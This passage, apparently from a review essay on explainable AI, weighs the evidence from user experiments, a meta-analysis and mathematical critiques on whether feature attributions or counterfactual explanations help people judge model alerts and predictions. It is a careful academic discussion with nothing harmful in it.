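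Participants rated counterfactuals clearly higher than causal explanations on both satisfaction and trust, but not significantly higher than the bare decision. The difference may therefore be due as much to the weakness of the causal sentences, which repeat a fact already on the screen, as to the appeal of counterfactuals. The causal sentences also pick out only one input and give no scores, so they aren't attributions, and we can't tell how people with a SHAP chart would have done.

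*Beyond Proxy Metrics* (Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley, 2026) examines whether language models can stand in for human participants. One of its tests is whether a model reproduces the order Warren and colleagues found, doing best with counterfactuals, next best with causal explanations and worst with neither. The trend among Warren and colleagues' human participants was significant, but the gap between counterfactual and causal explanations was about one answer in 40, which could easily be chance.

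The earlier experiments that Warren and colleagues review had mixed results. In one, about insulin doses, people who saw contrastive rules had a stronger sense of understanding the system than a control group did, but they were no better at predicting its behavior and tended to follow its advice even when it was wrong.

### Contrast and selection

Miller's theory holds that good explanations are contrastive and that they select a few causes from many. In *Do Explanations Improve the Quality of AI-assisted Human Decisions?*, Ibrahim, Ghassemi and Alhanai (2023) varied these two properties separately and also tested feature attributions. They recruited 559 people through Amazon's crowdwork site Mechanical Turk. Each participant looked at the profiles of 30 real defendants and rated, from 0 to 10, how likely each was to commit another crime before trial. One group saw only the profiles, another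 also saw a model's risk score, and four others saw the score with an explanation.

| Addition to the profile | What participants saw | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Risk score alone | No explanation | 0.56 |
| Complete attribution | The inputs that raised or lowered the score, ranked by SHAP | 0.54 |
| Selective attribution | Only the top input in each direction | 0.47 |
| Diverse counterfactuals | Three altered profiles with the opposite result, in which any of six inputs could change | 0.45 |
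| Selective counterfactuals | Three altered profiles in which only age, prior convictions and the level of the charge could change | 0.38 |

A gain of 0 means participants forecast no better than people without the model, and a gain of 1 means they did as well as the model. None of the explanations significantly improved on the risk score alone, and all four had a lower gain. The results support neither half of Miller's theory, since attributions had higher gains than counterfactuals and the fuller version of each had a higher gain than the selective one. But these differences are small and may be due to chance.

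Counterfactuals looked better when the model was wrong. In those cases, people who saw the diverse counterfactuals forecast significantly better than people who saw only the score, and no other group did. The diverse-counterfactual group was also the only one whose opinion of the model's accuracy tracked the accuracy they had experienced. An experiment on stroke rehabilitation also suggests that counterfactuals are better when the model is wrong. For someone who reviews alerts, the most valuable use of an explanation may be catching the model's mistakes.

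There are reasons for caution, though. The group did no better overall, so they presumably did somewhat worse when the model was right, as we would expect if the counterfactuals just made them trust it less. Ibrahim and colleagues also ran many tests on the same data, and one or two could have come out significant by luck. But only the people who saw the complete attributions had opinions of the model's fairness that tracked how evenly it treated black and white defendants.

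Some participants' comments pose a problem for the contrastive theory. One person ignored the counterfactuals because they showed "how the algorithm could have decided differently but not why", but on Miller's account the difference between the two outcomes is the explanation. Another participant found the altered profiles inappropriate because they had far too many convictions or an extreme change in age. That complaint is mostly about the software, which generated the profiles at random and prioritized variety over finding the closest case.

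The experiment's form of selection also differed somewhat from the kind Miller and Lipton describe. The selective counterfactuals restricted which inputs could change, but participants still had to compare three altered profiles with the real one. The selective attributions gave them only two inputs to read. The experiment therefore shortened the attributions much more than the counterfactuals.

### Points, ranges and house prices

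A point counterfactual doesn't show whether nearby values would have worked equally well. Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, expected people to learn more from interval counterfactuals, partly because of an earlier finding that people who make up their own counterfactuals for images tend to make broad, typical changes.

In their experiment, 236 people on Mechanical Turk estimated the prices of Dutch houses with a model's help. Each participant saw only one format: no explanation, SHAP scores, point counterfactuals or interval counterfactuals. The abstract incorrectly describes this as a within-subjects design, in which everyone would see every format. The counterfactuals showed how the house would have to differ for the model to predict a price €50,000 lower. The intervals spanned a tenth of each input's full range.

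The experiment had three rounds. First, participants saw 20 houses with the model's predictions and explanations, and estimated the true prices. Next, they saw 20 houses without the predictions or explanations, and estimated both the true price and the model's prediction. Finally, they decided for each of 30 houses whether to make the estimate themselves or leave it to the model. The table gives the errors in the first round, on a standardized scale.

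| Format | Change in error compared with no explanation | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Interval counterfactuals | −0.164 | below 0.05 |
| Point counterfactuals | −0.123 | 0.079 |
| SHAP scores | −0.097 | 0.163 |

Röber and colleagues write in their abstract that intervals were clearly superior to the other formats, but in the discussion they report no significant differences between the types of explanation. The estimate for intervals is only 0.04 better than for points and 0.07 better than for SHAP. Compared with the control group, intervals passed the usual test of significance and points narrowly missed it, but that is not evidence that intervals are better than points.

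In the second round, no format made people significantly better at estimating prices or at predicting the model's estimates. In the third, the interval group left the estimate to the model significantly more often than the control group, while the point and SHAP groups did not. This difference disappeared for the half of the houses where the researchers hid three of the ten facts.

The intervals may simply have made the model more persuasive, although Röber and colleagues interpret the smaller errors in the first round as better understanding of the model. Participants could see the model's prediction while they estimated the price. Staying close to it would probably have worked well, since in the third round they tended to make larger errors when they relied on themselves than when they followed the model. Persuasion would also explain why the interval group later relied on the model more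 but showed no improvement in predicting it. The researchers didn't vary the model's accuracy, so we don't know whether the interval group would have trusted a bad model just as readily.

### Which counterfactual, and for which decision

These experiments provide stronger evidence that counterfactuals are better than no explanation than that they are better than feature attributions, and even the advantage over no explanation may hold only for certain types of counterfactual. Researchers have proposed more than 100 methods of generating counterfactuals. According to a review that Warren and colleagues cite, only 21% of 117 papers on counterfactuals included any test with users, and about 7% tested the specific property that a method was supposed to have.

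Many of the methods look for the smallest change, but people may not prefer it. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues, 2025) reports a small pilot study in which 20 crowdworkers preferred the closest counterfactual in only about 64% of cases. The study concerned people who want to change a decision about themselves and so care how much effort a change would take. A reviewer doesn't have that reason to prefer one counterfactual to another, but she might, for example, prefer one that involves a reading she can check.

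The experiments were also a poor test of the argument from Fernández-Loría and colleagues, which is about decisions with a threshold. Ibrahim and colleagues asked for a rating from 0 to 10, and Röber and colleagues asked for a price. The researchers set a threshold to generate the counterfactuals, at a risk score of 5 or a price €50,000 lower, but the participants' task had none. For a task like that, an explanation of the whole score should be at least as useful as a counterfactual. The alcohol app had a real threshold, but none of its users saw an attribution. Wang and Yin did test both formats with a yes-or-no prediction, and their results on reoffending favored attributions.

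## The case that neither format wins in general

In experiments, attributions have helped more in some settings and counterfactuals in others, mostly by small margins. Some researchers find this unsurprising because they think most of the benefit of a decision aid comes from the model's prediction, and an explanation helps further only when its form suits the task.

An experiment in *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues, 2020) fits this view. Participants made yes-or-no predictions about people's incomes or about whether defendants would reoffend. Some worked alone, some saw a model's prediction, and some saw both the prediction and a rule that explained it. According to *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022), average accuracy on incomes was 64%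 for people working alone, 70% with the prediction, and 73% with the prediction and the rule. On reoffending, it was 64%, 64% and 60%. Alufaisan and colleagues concluded that the predictions tended to help and the explanations did not.

### Fitting the explanation to the task

The idea that form has to suit the task comes from research on graphs and tables. Researchers had long disagreed about which was better when Iris Vessey proposed in 1991 that it depends on the task. Her cognitive fit theory holds that people solve a problem quickly and accurately when the form of the information matches what the task requires. When it doesn't match, they have to convert the information in their heads, which takes time and working memory and can lead to mistakes.

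Vessey and Galletta (1991), in *Cognitive Fit*, tested this on 128 business students, using a year of deposits and withdrawals shown as a graph or a table. Finding the month with the biggest gap between deposits and withdrawals is a spatial task. A graph makes the gap visible, while a table requires twelve subtractions. Reporting the exact deposits for one month is a symbolic task, and a table gives the answer directly. The students did markedly better on symbolic tasks when they used a table. They also preferred tables in general, but Vessey and Galletta advise designers to study people's tasks instead of trying to satisfy their preferences. If that advice carries over to explanations, the clinicians' preference for attributions is weak evidence about which format would help them.

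An explanation format that suits the task badly may hurt some people more than others. *Decision making with visualizations*, a review of research on charts and maps, describes an experiment in which people looked for the most important points in a network diagram. People with less working memory were slower than the rest when the diagram suited the task badly, but not when it suited the task well. A badly matched explanation might therefore do the most harm to a nurse who is already keeping several patients in mind.

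*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) applies the theory to explanations of predictions. A nurse who has to decide quickly whether an alarm is genuine doesn't need to imagine a different patient, so a counterfactual may give her extra work for little benefit. A short list of the main inputs should suit her better.

Counterfactuals can help more when the task is to plan a change. Suppose a loan officer wants to offer a refused applicant a smaller loan that the model would accept. A counterfactual can give the amount, while an attribution only scores how much each feature of the original application contributed to the refusal. But a counterfactual only shows how to change the model's output. A drug that slowed the patient's heart would silence the nurse's alarm but might not make the patient safer.

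The evidence for these predictions is thin. Haag cites one experiment in which counterfactuals supported exploratory learning, and another in which highlighted words gave little or no help to people classifying online comments as toxic or harmless. The second result fits the predictions poorly, because highlighting words is a form of attribution and the task was a quick classification.

The theory can also be made to fit either result. It mainly covers broad types of task, such as spatial and symbolic ones, and *Decision making with visualizations* notes that beyond these it is unclear how to predict whether a display and a task will match. Attributions and counterfactuals don't fit neatly into either type, since the same Shapley values can appear as bars or as a column of numbers. One could also argue that counterfactuals suit a quick classification better, because accepting or rejecting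 an alert is a yes-or-no decision and counterfactuals show what that decision depends on. Researchers therefore need to state their prediction before they test the theory.

### What 33 studies add up to

Haag's main contribution is a meta-analysis, which pools the results of many experiments. A search of three databases, followed by a search through citations, led to 27 articles containing 33 studies. To qualify, a study had to meet these conditions:

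- It tested attributions, counterfactuals or explanations by example in an experiment on people.
- It had a control group with either no support or AI-only support.
- Each participant had only one kind of support, because people who try several may carry over what they learn from one to the next.
- Each decision was simply right or wrong, or the results could be converted to that form.
- Participants saw the explanation while they were deciding, not afterwards.
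- The task was to judge the case itself, not to predict what the model would say.

Haag also needed to know how much individual accuracy varied within each group. With that, every result could be expressed as a standardized mean difference, which is the gap between two groups' averages divided by the spread of individual scores. Results from experiments on fake hotel reviews and on insulin doses can then be put on the same scale.

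The table gives the pooled results. The 95% intervals show the range of average effects that fit the data reasonably well. The last column is based on an assumed spread (standard deviation) of 15 percentage points in individual accuracy.

| Comparison | Gain in standard deviations | 95% interval | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explained AI against no support | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 | 7.8 |
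| Explained AI against AI-only support | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 | 1.4 |
| The same, in studies at low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 | 0.8 |
| Attributions against AI-only support | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.19 | 1.7 |
| Counterfactuals against AI-only support | −0.02 | −0.26 to 0.21 | −0.3 |
| Examples against AI-only support | 0.07 | −0.14 to 0.27 | 1.1 |

People did much better with an explained prediction than with no help (0.52), but only slightly better than with the prediction alone (0.09). These figures come from partly different experiments, so we can't subtract one from the other to find exactly how much the prediction contributed. Still, the gap is large enough that the prediction very likely accounted for most of the improvement.

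The gain from attributions is under 2 percentage points. It may well be smaller, since the spread in most of the groups that Schemmer and colleagues list was between 5 and 15 points, and a spread of 10 would make the gain 1.1 points. A small gain could still be worth having. With a gain of 1.7 points, a bank that reviews 10,000 alerts a month would make about 170 more correct decisions each month, though it would have to weigh that against the time analysts spend reading explanations.

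Weaknesses in the experiments may account for part of the gain. Haag assessed each study with a standard checklist for randomized trials and rated 17 at low risk of bias, 12 as raising some concerns and 4 at high risk. Common problems were not explaining how people were assigned to groups and removing participants after assignment. The average gain over AI-only support was 0.05 in the low-risk studies, 0.11 in those with some concerns, and 0.28 in the high-risk ones. Without the high-risk studies, the overall gain falls from 0.09 to 0.07 and narrowly loses statistical significance.

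### Why "no significant difference" doesn't mean "equal"

Haag found no significant difference between the three types of explanation (p = 0.49). If they were all equally good, differences at least this large would occur by chance about half the time. But too little data could also produce this result, even if the explanations did differ.

The estimate for counterfactuals is especially imprecise. With a spread of 15 points, its interval runs from a loss of about 4 percentage points to a gain of about 3. A rough calculation from the two intervals, which ignores that some studies used one control group for both formats, suggests that attributions could be almost 6 points better than counterfactuals or almost 2 points worse. A hospital would care about a difference of 6 points. As with the house prices in the experiment by Röber and colleagues, a significant gain for only one format doesn't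 show that it is better than the other.

Even a precise estimate would be hard to interpret because Haag counts more than counterfactuals in the counterfactual group. Going by the appendix, six articles compare this group with AI-only support, and two of those articles tested rules. Haag treats these rules as "anchors", which give conditions that are enough to keep the prediction the same, as did the rules that Brown and colleagues showed to clinicians. For the nurse's alarm, the anchor would be "high heart rate and low oxygen", since the alarm then sounds at any age. Haag groups anchors with counterfactuals because both concern changes to the inputs, but acknowledges that they are logical opposites. The nurse could learn from the anchor that age makes no difference to this alarm, but not that a normal oxygen reading alone would silence it.

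The rules also had uneven results. In the article by Alufaisan and colleagues, one of the two, scores were 3 points higher with the rules on incomes and 4 points lower on reoffending. In the other, an experiment on insulin doses, people scored 70% with the rules and 65% without, but only 15 people saw the rules. Leaving out the anchors could therefore move the average for counterfactuals in either direction. Another of the six articles presented its counterfactuals as highlighted words in tweets, which is very different from showing a reviewer a changed version of a case.

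The inclusion criteria made the pooled studies more comparable but excluded a lot of evidence. The lack of a suitable control group alone ruled out 82 articles. Several of the experiments most relevant to the two formats don't meet the criteria either. Brown and colleagues did not ask for decisions about patients, Röber and colleagues asked for house prices, which are not simply right or wrong, and Warren and colleagues tested whether people could predict the app's classifications.

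Leaving out tasks like the one in the alcohol experiment may put counterfactuals at a disadvantage, because some of their better results have come from tasks where people predict the model's output. The omission is reasonable if the aim is to find out whether people make better decisions, but it means the meta-analysis can't show whether one format helps people understand the model better than the other.

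Excluding studies in which each participant tries several formats also has a drawback, because these studies can compare people with themselves, which reduces the noise from differences in ability between participants. They could therefore help detect a difference as small as the one between attributions and counterfactuals, provided the researchers accounted for the effects of practice.

### An earlier synthesis with much of the same data

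Schemmer and colleagues reached a similar conclusion four years earlier from only nine articles. People given AI support with explanations outperformed people working alone by 0.59 standard deviations. They outperformed people given AI support without explanations by 0.07, with an interval from −0.15 to 0.30. The second comparison used 999 observations, while Haag's had 7,706 participants.

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because eight of the nine articles are also among Haag's 27. Schemmer and colleagues also defined explanation more broadly, counting even a display of the model's confidence. Only four of their 11 comparisons with AI-only support tested attributions. The rest tested rules, examples or confidence ratings, so the average provides little evidence about the choice between attributions and counterfactuals.

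The results did differ greatly between types of data. With text, such as reviews to check for deception, people with explained AI beat people working alone by 0.72 standard deviations. With tables of facts about a case, which is what many alert reviewers see, the gain was only 0.01. Seven of the eight table comparisons were about how defendants would behave, which is hard for both people and models to predict, so the small gain doesn't show that explained AI is useless for tables. A pooled average can therefore depend heavily on which tasks researchers happened to choose.

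Schemmer and colleagues also calculated a prediction interval, which estimates the range of true effects to expect in new studies. For explained AI against AI-only support, it ran from −0.59 to 0.74. With a spread of 15 points, that means anything from a loss of about 9 percentage points to a gain of about 11. A team building an alert system therefore can't assume that an average close to zero applies to its own reviewers.

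### A placebo explanation

People who see an explanation might do better than people who see only a prediction, whatever the explanation's content. A chart might make them slow down, for example, or take the task more seriously. Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020) controlled for this in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* by giving one group a placebo, a bar chart of random importance scores.

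They showed 796 people on Mechanical Turk explanations of two models that predicted the prices of Airbnb listings, and asked which model would be more accurate in the real world. One model was trained on listings in New York and the other on listings in Los Angeles. The researchers tested both on New York listings, so the New York model was the right answer. Each participant made ten choices with one type of explanation, and all types used the same style of bar chart. Besides the placebo, the types were SHAP scores and the weights of two simple linear models, ridge and lasso. In the "dense" version of the data, every listing had values for the same 19 numerical inputs. The "sparse" version added eight inputs, most of them yes-or-no categories.

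| Correct choices | Overall | Dense data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 61.6% | 52.6% | 69.5% |
| Random scores | 54.8% | 49.5% | 60.2% |
| Lasso | 54.2% | 54.1% | 54.3% |
| Ridge | 50.9% | 55.1% | 46.7% |

With the random scores, people chose correctly 54.8% of the time, more often than with either of the linear models. On the sparse data, they were right 60.2% of the time. Dinu and colleagues suspect that people without useful information chose the model with the smaller error on the listing they were shown, despite instructions not to. That strategy would have given the right answer in six of the ten sparse cases and five of the ten dense ones, very close to the actual results. Without the placebo group, the researchers could easily have credited the explanations with this success.

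SHAP beat the placebo by about 9 points on the sparse data but only 3 on the dense data. Ridge scored highest on the dense data and lowest on the sparse data. The ranking of the explanations changed with the data even though the participants' task and the style of chart stayed the same, which supports the view that no format is best everywhere. It also suggests that cognitive fit, the match between display and task, only partly determines how well an explanation works.

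The experiment is limited as evidence about alerts because choosing between two models is a job for the person who buys or builds a system, not the nurse who responds to it. It also didn't test counterfactuals, and outperforming a placebo might be just as hard for them. Two articles in Haag's meta-analysis included groups with random explanations, but Haag used only the groups with genuine ones. The pooled gain of 0.09 is therefore a gain over no explanation, and some of it could be a placebo effect.

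### Eight groups, one result

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Silva, Schrum and colleagues, 2022) compared more formats at once than most other studies have. Its 286 participants read short scenarios about imaginary people and answered multiple-choice questions that required common sense. A virtual assistant suggested an answer to each question, and its suggestions were wrong for 5 of the 14 main questions. One group saw only the suggestions, and the other seven also saw explanations. The attributions gave each part of the scenario a relevance score. The counterfactuals described the second most likely answer and how the scenario would have to change to make it the best one.

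The groups did not differ significantly in accuracy, in how long they took, or in how often they followed the assistant, but they rated the explanations differently on a questionnaire scored from 30 to 210. The average was 177 for counterfactuals, 167 for attributions, and 158 for the group with no explanation. Only counterfactuals scored significantly higher than no explanation, and their lead over attributions was not significant. The clinicians in the study by Brown and colleagues had the opposite preference, so even ratings don't consistently favor one format.

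The lack of a difference in accuracy is weak evidence that the formats are equally useful. With about 36 people in each group, comparing two groups can reliably detect only differences of roughly two-thirds of a standard deviation or more, which is about six times the average gain from attributions in the meta-analysis. Silva and colleagues also wrote the explanations themselves instead of generating them from a model, which probably made them clearer than those people would see in practice.

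People who rated the explanations more highly also answered slightly more questions correctly, which Silva and colleagues take as a sign that explainability improves performance. But the correlation was only 0.15, and the causation could run the other way. Participants saw the correct answer and their running score after every question, so those who were doing well may have rated the explanations more generously.

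Haag classifies the group without explanations as having had no support, although its members saw the assistant's suggestions like everyone else. This study therefore counts toward the gain of 0.52 over no support, when it belongs in the comparison with AI-only support. That comparison includes so few studies of counterfactuals that leaving one out matters.

### What an average can hide

Supporters of either format can reply that an average across tasks doesn't show how well their format works on the tasks that suit it best. Outside research on explanations, there is good evidence that the form of a decision aid can make a large difference. Keller, Czienskowski and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Assessment in Peacekeeping*, taught people to classify vehicles approaching a military checkpoint as hostile or not, based on three yes-or-no facts. One group learned a short decision tree that could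 give an answer after a single question. Another learned a complete tree that always asked all three questions, and a third learned a table of all eight combinations. Although the three aids classified every vehicle identically, people learned the short tree faster, applied it more accurately under time pressure and remembered it better. All these effects were large.

These people had to work out the answer themselves, whereas a nurse with an alert already has the model's answer. She can do fairly well by following the model, so a clearer explanation has less room to improve her accuracy, and it could matter most when the model is wrong.

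The pooled results weakly support the reply about averages. In Haag's comparison with AI-only support, half of the variation between results was beyond what chance would explain. But most of this came from five unusual results, and when Haag removed them, the share fell to 15% while the average gain hardly changed. If the task made a big difference to how well explanations work, we might expect the results to vary more than that.

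However, Haag included only classification tasks, which may have been too similar to show the effect. The theory predicts that counterfactuals will be most useful when people plan a change, and data on classification can't test that. Testing it would require an experiment in which some people judge alerts and others plan changes, with half of each group using attributions and half using counterfactuals. Until someone runs one, cognitive fit is a plausible but unestablished explanation for the mixed results.

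The other reply is that accuracy is only one kind of help. Haag acknowledges that the meta-analysis leaves out decision time, cognitive load, confidence, learning, and whether people trust the model to the right degree. If two formats lead to equally accurate decisions but one takes half as long to read, a busy hospital ward should choose the faster one. Equal accuracy can also hide a difference in reliance. If the model is right about as often as the participants are, an explanation that makes people accept more of its advice, right or wrong, could produce the same average accuracy as one that makes them more skeptical.

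## What each format lets a user infer about the model

An explanation can be correct and still lead a careful reader to a wrong conclusion about the model. Suppose a model with a single input, x, gives a score of 0 at the baseline x = 0, 10 at x = 5, 8 at x = 6 and 6 at x = 7. For a case with x = 6, the attribution to x must be +8, because attributions add up to the difference between the prediction and the baseline score. Raising x to 7 would lower the score to 6, but a reader who sees +8 could easily conclude that raising x would increase the score.

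A different model might score 0, 6, 8 and 10 at the same four points. The attribution at x = 6 would again be +8, but this model's score rises with x. Someone who sees only the attribution can't tell the two models apart.

### Guessing, in the worst case

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that this problem is general. Their theorem covers every attribution method with two properties:

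- Completeness means that the scores sum to the model's output for the case minus its average output over the baseline.
- Linearity means that if the model just adds up separate functions of its inputs, with no joint effects, each input gets the score it would have if its own function were the whole model.

SHAP has both properties. So does Integrated Gradients, the method behind the attributions that Brown and colleagues showed to clinicians.

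The theorem also assumes that the input can vary continuously around its actual value, and that the baseline includes values outside the range the user is asking about. The model must also come from a family flexible enough to behave in any way within that range and follow a simple bent line outside it, as neural networks of reasonable size are. The theorem doesn't cover the nurse's alarm because its inputs are yes-or-no facts, although Bilodeau and colleagues write that the proof extends to inputs with more than a few distinct values.

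Suppose a user has a rule for deciding, from the attribution alone, whether a model's output rises or falls as an input increases. The rule has a worst-case chance of being right among models whose output rises, and a worst-case chance among models whose output falls. The theorem is that these two chances can't add up to more than 1. Tossing a coin already reaches 1 (½ + ½), and so does always answering "rises" (1 + 0).

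The proof shows that any attribution can occur with any behavior near the case, because changing the model elsewhere can give the attribution any value while leaving that behavior intact. So for every model whose output rises near the case, there is another with the same attribution whose output falls there. A rule that infers the direction from the attribution must be wrong about at least one of them.

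A person with a SHAP chart therefore has no guarantee of doing better than chance unless she knows more about the model. She may still do better on a real model, since trained models may be much better behaved than the ones in the proof. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the survival measure. The conclusion may well be true, but it doesn't follow from the values.

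In an experiment with real data, researchers trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets. Five were tables, on subjects such as credit applications and the origin of wines, and three were collections of small images. For a sample of cases, the researchers moved one input at a time by up to a tenth of its range and checked two things: whether raising the input increased the output more than lowering it did, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that input. Guesses about these results based on SHAP or Integrated Gradients were close to chance in almost all tests. Methods that use only the model's behavior near the case, such as LIME, sometimes did much better on the tables, but not on the images.

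These guesses used only the sign and size of each score. A reviewer who knows the subject might guess better, but she would be relying on her own knowledge, not the explanation.

Linear models are an exception. If each unit of an input always adds the same amount to the score, the reader can divide the attribution by the input's distance from the baseline to get that amount. She needs to do the division because the attribution's sign alone can mislead her. An applicant with a below-average income may get a negative attribution for income even if more income always raises the score. Very small changes are another exception, but only for methods that measure the model's slope at the case. SHAP and Integrated Gradients are unreliable for small changes too, because they also depend on how the model behaves far from the case.

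Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model again with changed inputs. By their formula, if the output never changes faster than the input, five runs give a better than 90% chance of detecting that a 5% change in one input can move the output by 1%. For ten inputs that vary together, the same test takes about 20,000 runs. This makes it practical for a computer to check one suspicious reading, but much less practical to explore every combination of inputs.

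### An irrelevant input with a high score

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues argued in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) that Shapley values have mathematical problems when used to measure feature importance, and that fixing these problems adds complications, such as a need for causal reasoning. They also argued that the values don't suit what people want from explanations.

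Feature attributions depend on which values stand in for absent inputs, and fixing one problem with those values can cause another. Suppose a bedside monitor and a wrist sensor always report the same heart rate, and the model uses only the monitor. If the software fills in absent readings with other patients' values, it correctly gives the wrist sensor no credit, but it has to run the model on impossible patients whose two readings differ. Allowing only plausible combinations avoids this, but because the monitor's reading can be inferred from the wrist sensor's, the software splits the credit equally between them. The nurse may then check a sensor that the model ignores.

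Marques-Silva and Huang (2024), in *Explainability is Not a Game*, constructed a small classifier in which the scores point to the wrong inputs entirely. A college predicts how many extracurricular activities a student will take up, from 0 to 7, using three facts:

| Student | Humanities | Arts | Sciences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honors, any household | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Not honors, non-urban household | 0 | 4 | 0 |
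| Not honors, urban household | 0 | 7 | 0 |

A model predicts 1 for an honors student from an urban household who studies science. As long as she is an honors student, changing where she lives or what she studies can't change the prediction. If she were not an honors student, the prediction would be 0.

The baseline is about 1.42, the average over all 12 possible students. Her Shapley values are 0 for honors status, +0.08 for the urban household and −0.5 for science. Honors status gets 0 because its effects cancel exactly when averaged over every order in which we could learn the three facts about her. If we know nothing else about her, learning that she is an honors student lowers the expected number from 1.42 to 1. If we already know that she studies science, learning this raises it from 0.5 to 1.

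The scores also depend on the model's predictions for students quite unlike her. If the model predicted 2 and 3 activities for the arts students without honors, instead of 4 and 7, her honors status would have the largest score, at +0.28, even though the predictions for honors students would be unchanged.

It is hard to say how often this matters. Marques-Silva and Huang checked every yes-or-no classifier with four yes-or-no inputs and found no complete reversal like this one, in which every relevant input scores zero and every irrelevant input has a nonzero score. Milder mismatches were common, and the most frequent kind occurred in more than 99% of the classifiers. In *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026), Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva give examples of complete reversals in models with continuous inputs and outputs, including some whose output changes gradually,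 so the problem isn't confined to small yes-or-no classifiers. But they built these models to show the flaw, and trained models may not resemble them.

### Replies and repairs

Defenders of SHAP can say that critics fault it for not doing something it was never meant to do. An attribution is meant to explain the gap between a prediction and a baseline, not to predict what a change would do. The college predicts 0.42 fewer activities for this student than for the average one, mainly because the high numbers all belong to arts students and she studies science. That explanation of the gap is correct. In the one-input example, x = 6 also correctly explains why the score is 8 points above the baseline.

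This reply is sound, but it excludes much of what people use the charts for. A nurse who wants to know which reading an alarm depends on is asking what would happen to the alarm if a reading changed, and a chart of "feature importance" looks like an answer to that question.

Researchers also defend SHAP by citing its "demonstrated effectiveness" and its part in discoveries published in leading journals. Létoffé and colleagues quote this defense and respond that popularity can't establish rigor. A better defense would be evidence that people make better decisions with SHAP than without it, but the experiments so far suggest at most a small gain.

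The critics also propose a repair in *The Explanation Game* (Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé, 2025), which keeps the Shapley formula but changes the value given to each group of inputs. A group is worth 1 if fixing its values guarantees the prediction, whatever the other inputs are, and 0 otherwise. Honors status alone guarantees the student's prediction, so it scores 1 and the other two facts score 0. Under this rule, an input scores 0 exactly when it is irrelevant.

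For both the nurse's alarm and the three-input system of Fernández-Loría and colleagues, the corrected scores equal the Shapley values for the decision, so they also don't show whether one change is enough or two are needed. They leave out the 15 points that age added to the nurse's alarm, so a nurse who suspects that the model simply flags old people couldn't use them to check. The correction removes misleading credit, but a reviewer would still need counterfactuals to learn what would reverse the decision.

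For complex models, the software checks the guarantee only against a sample of cases, so it may not hold for others. Létoffé and colleagues compared the corrected rankings with SHAP's on 11 datasets, using a 0-to-1 measure of overlap that gives the most weight to the top few inputs. The average overlap ranged from 0 on images of handwritten digits to 0.84 on a small table of iris measurements. They describe this as essentially no correlation. That is too strong for the iris data but fair for several of the larger datasets. The two kinds of score often disagree, but the comparison involved no human users, so it doesn't show that people would decide better with the corrected ones.

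### One route among many

A counterfactual is easier to interpret correctly because it describes something the model does. Suppose the one-input model triggers an alert at a score of 7 or more, and its score follows straight lines between the points given earlier. At x = 6 the score is 8, so there is an alert. The nearest whole-number counterfactual is x = 7, where the score is 6 and there is no alert. A reader can be certain of that result, but might also conclude that lower values of x are more dangerous. This is right for x = 5, where the score is 10, but wrong for x = 3, where the score is 6 and there is again no alert. The counterfactual shows one change that removes the alert, but doesn't show that a change in the opposite direction can also remove it.

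The number of routes to a different decision grows quickly with more inputs. Choudhury and colleagues used a decision tree with just five inputs to decide on loans, and generated 15 counterfactuals for each refused application. In *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*, Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues (2020) looked for counterfactuals that did not change one of the three inputs that SHAP or LIME ranked highest. On two of their three datasets about income and credit, they could still find eight different, equally valid counterfactuals for almost every case.

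The nearest counterfactual can also be implausible. As Choudhury and colleagues point out, going from a high school diploma to a master's degree may be a short distance in the data but is not a realistic way to get a loan. They discarded counterfactuals that seemed unrealistic or counterintuitive, including any that lowered income or credit score. If a changed patient combines readings that never occur together, the model may have learned nothing about such patients, so its output for them is little help to a reviewer judging whether the alarm was reasonable.

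In a pilot study by the same researchers, people playing refused loan applicants picked the nearer of two counterfactuals in 63.81% of cases, compared with the 50% expected by chance. This suggests that distance is a weak guide to what people find acceptable. However, the researchers had selected pairs in which ordinary distance favored one option and a distance weighted by their own estimates of difficulty favored the other, so the figure doesn't show how often people would prefer the nearest counterfactual in general.

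One participant commented that they would rather move from a private employer to a government job than ask for a smaller loan, which was not what the researchers' weights implied. Others chose an option only because the alternative required an implausibly large change. In a larger study, a model that gave each person their own weights and limits predicted 84.37% of choices. A single formula for the size of a change is unlikely to suit everyone, so a hospital can't assume that a change its software scores as small will seem small to its nurses.

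### Changing the record and changing the patient

Both formats describe how a model responds to different data, but they don't show what would happen if somebody treated a patient or changed a customer's circumstances.

In practice, inputs rarely change one at a time. The nurse's counterfactual with normal oxygen keeps the heart rate high and gives a score of 45. If she gives the patient oxygen and the heart slows as a result, the score will be 25. Mothilal and colleagues state that their definitions assume independent inputs, and they leave the causal links between inputs for later work. Attributions have the same limitation, since the Shapley calculation also combines readings without accounting for whether one would affect another.

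An input can predict an outcome without causing it. Patients on high-flow oxygen tend to be sicker, so a model may raise the risk score when a patient is receiving it. A counterfactual might then show that the alarm would not have gone off if the patient had been receiving less oxygen, and an attribution might show that the treatment contributed heavily to the score. Both would be accurate about the model, but a nurse who took either as medical advice and turned the oxygen down could do serious harm.

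If the low oxygen reading is instead an error caused by a loose sensor, correcting it leaves the patient's heart rate and age unchanged, so the new score is exactly the counterfactual's 45. Reviewers can therefore use counterfactuals quite safely to check whether an alert depends on doubtful data, but they need medical or other outside knowledge to decide what to do about a reading that is real.

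### What people conclude in practice

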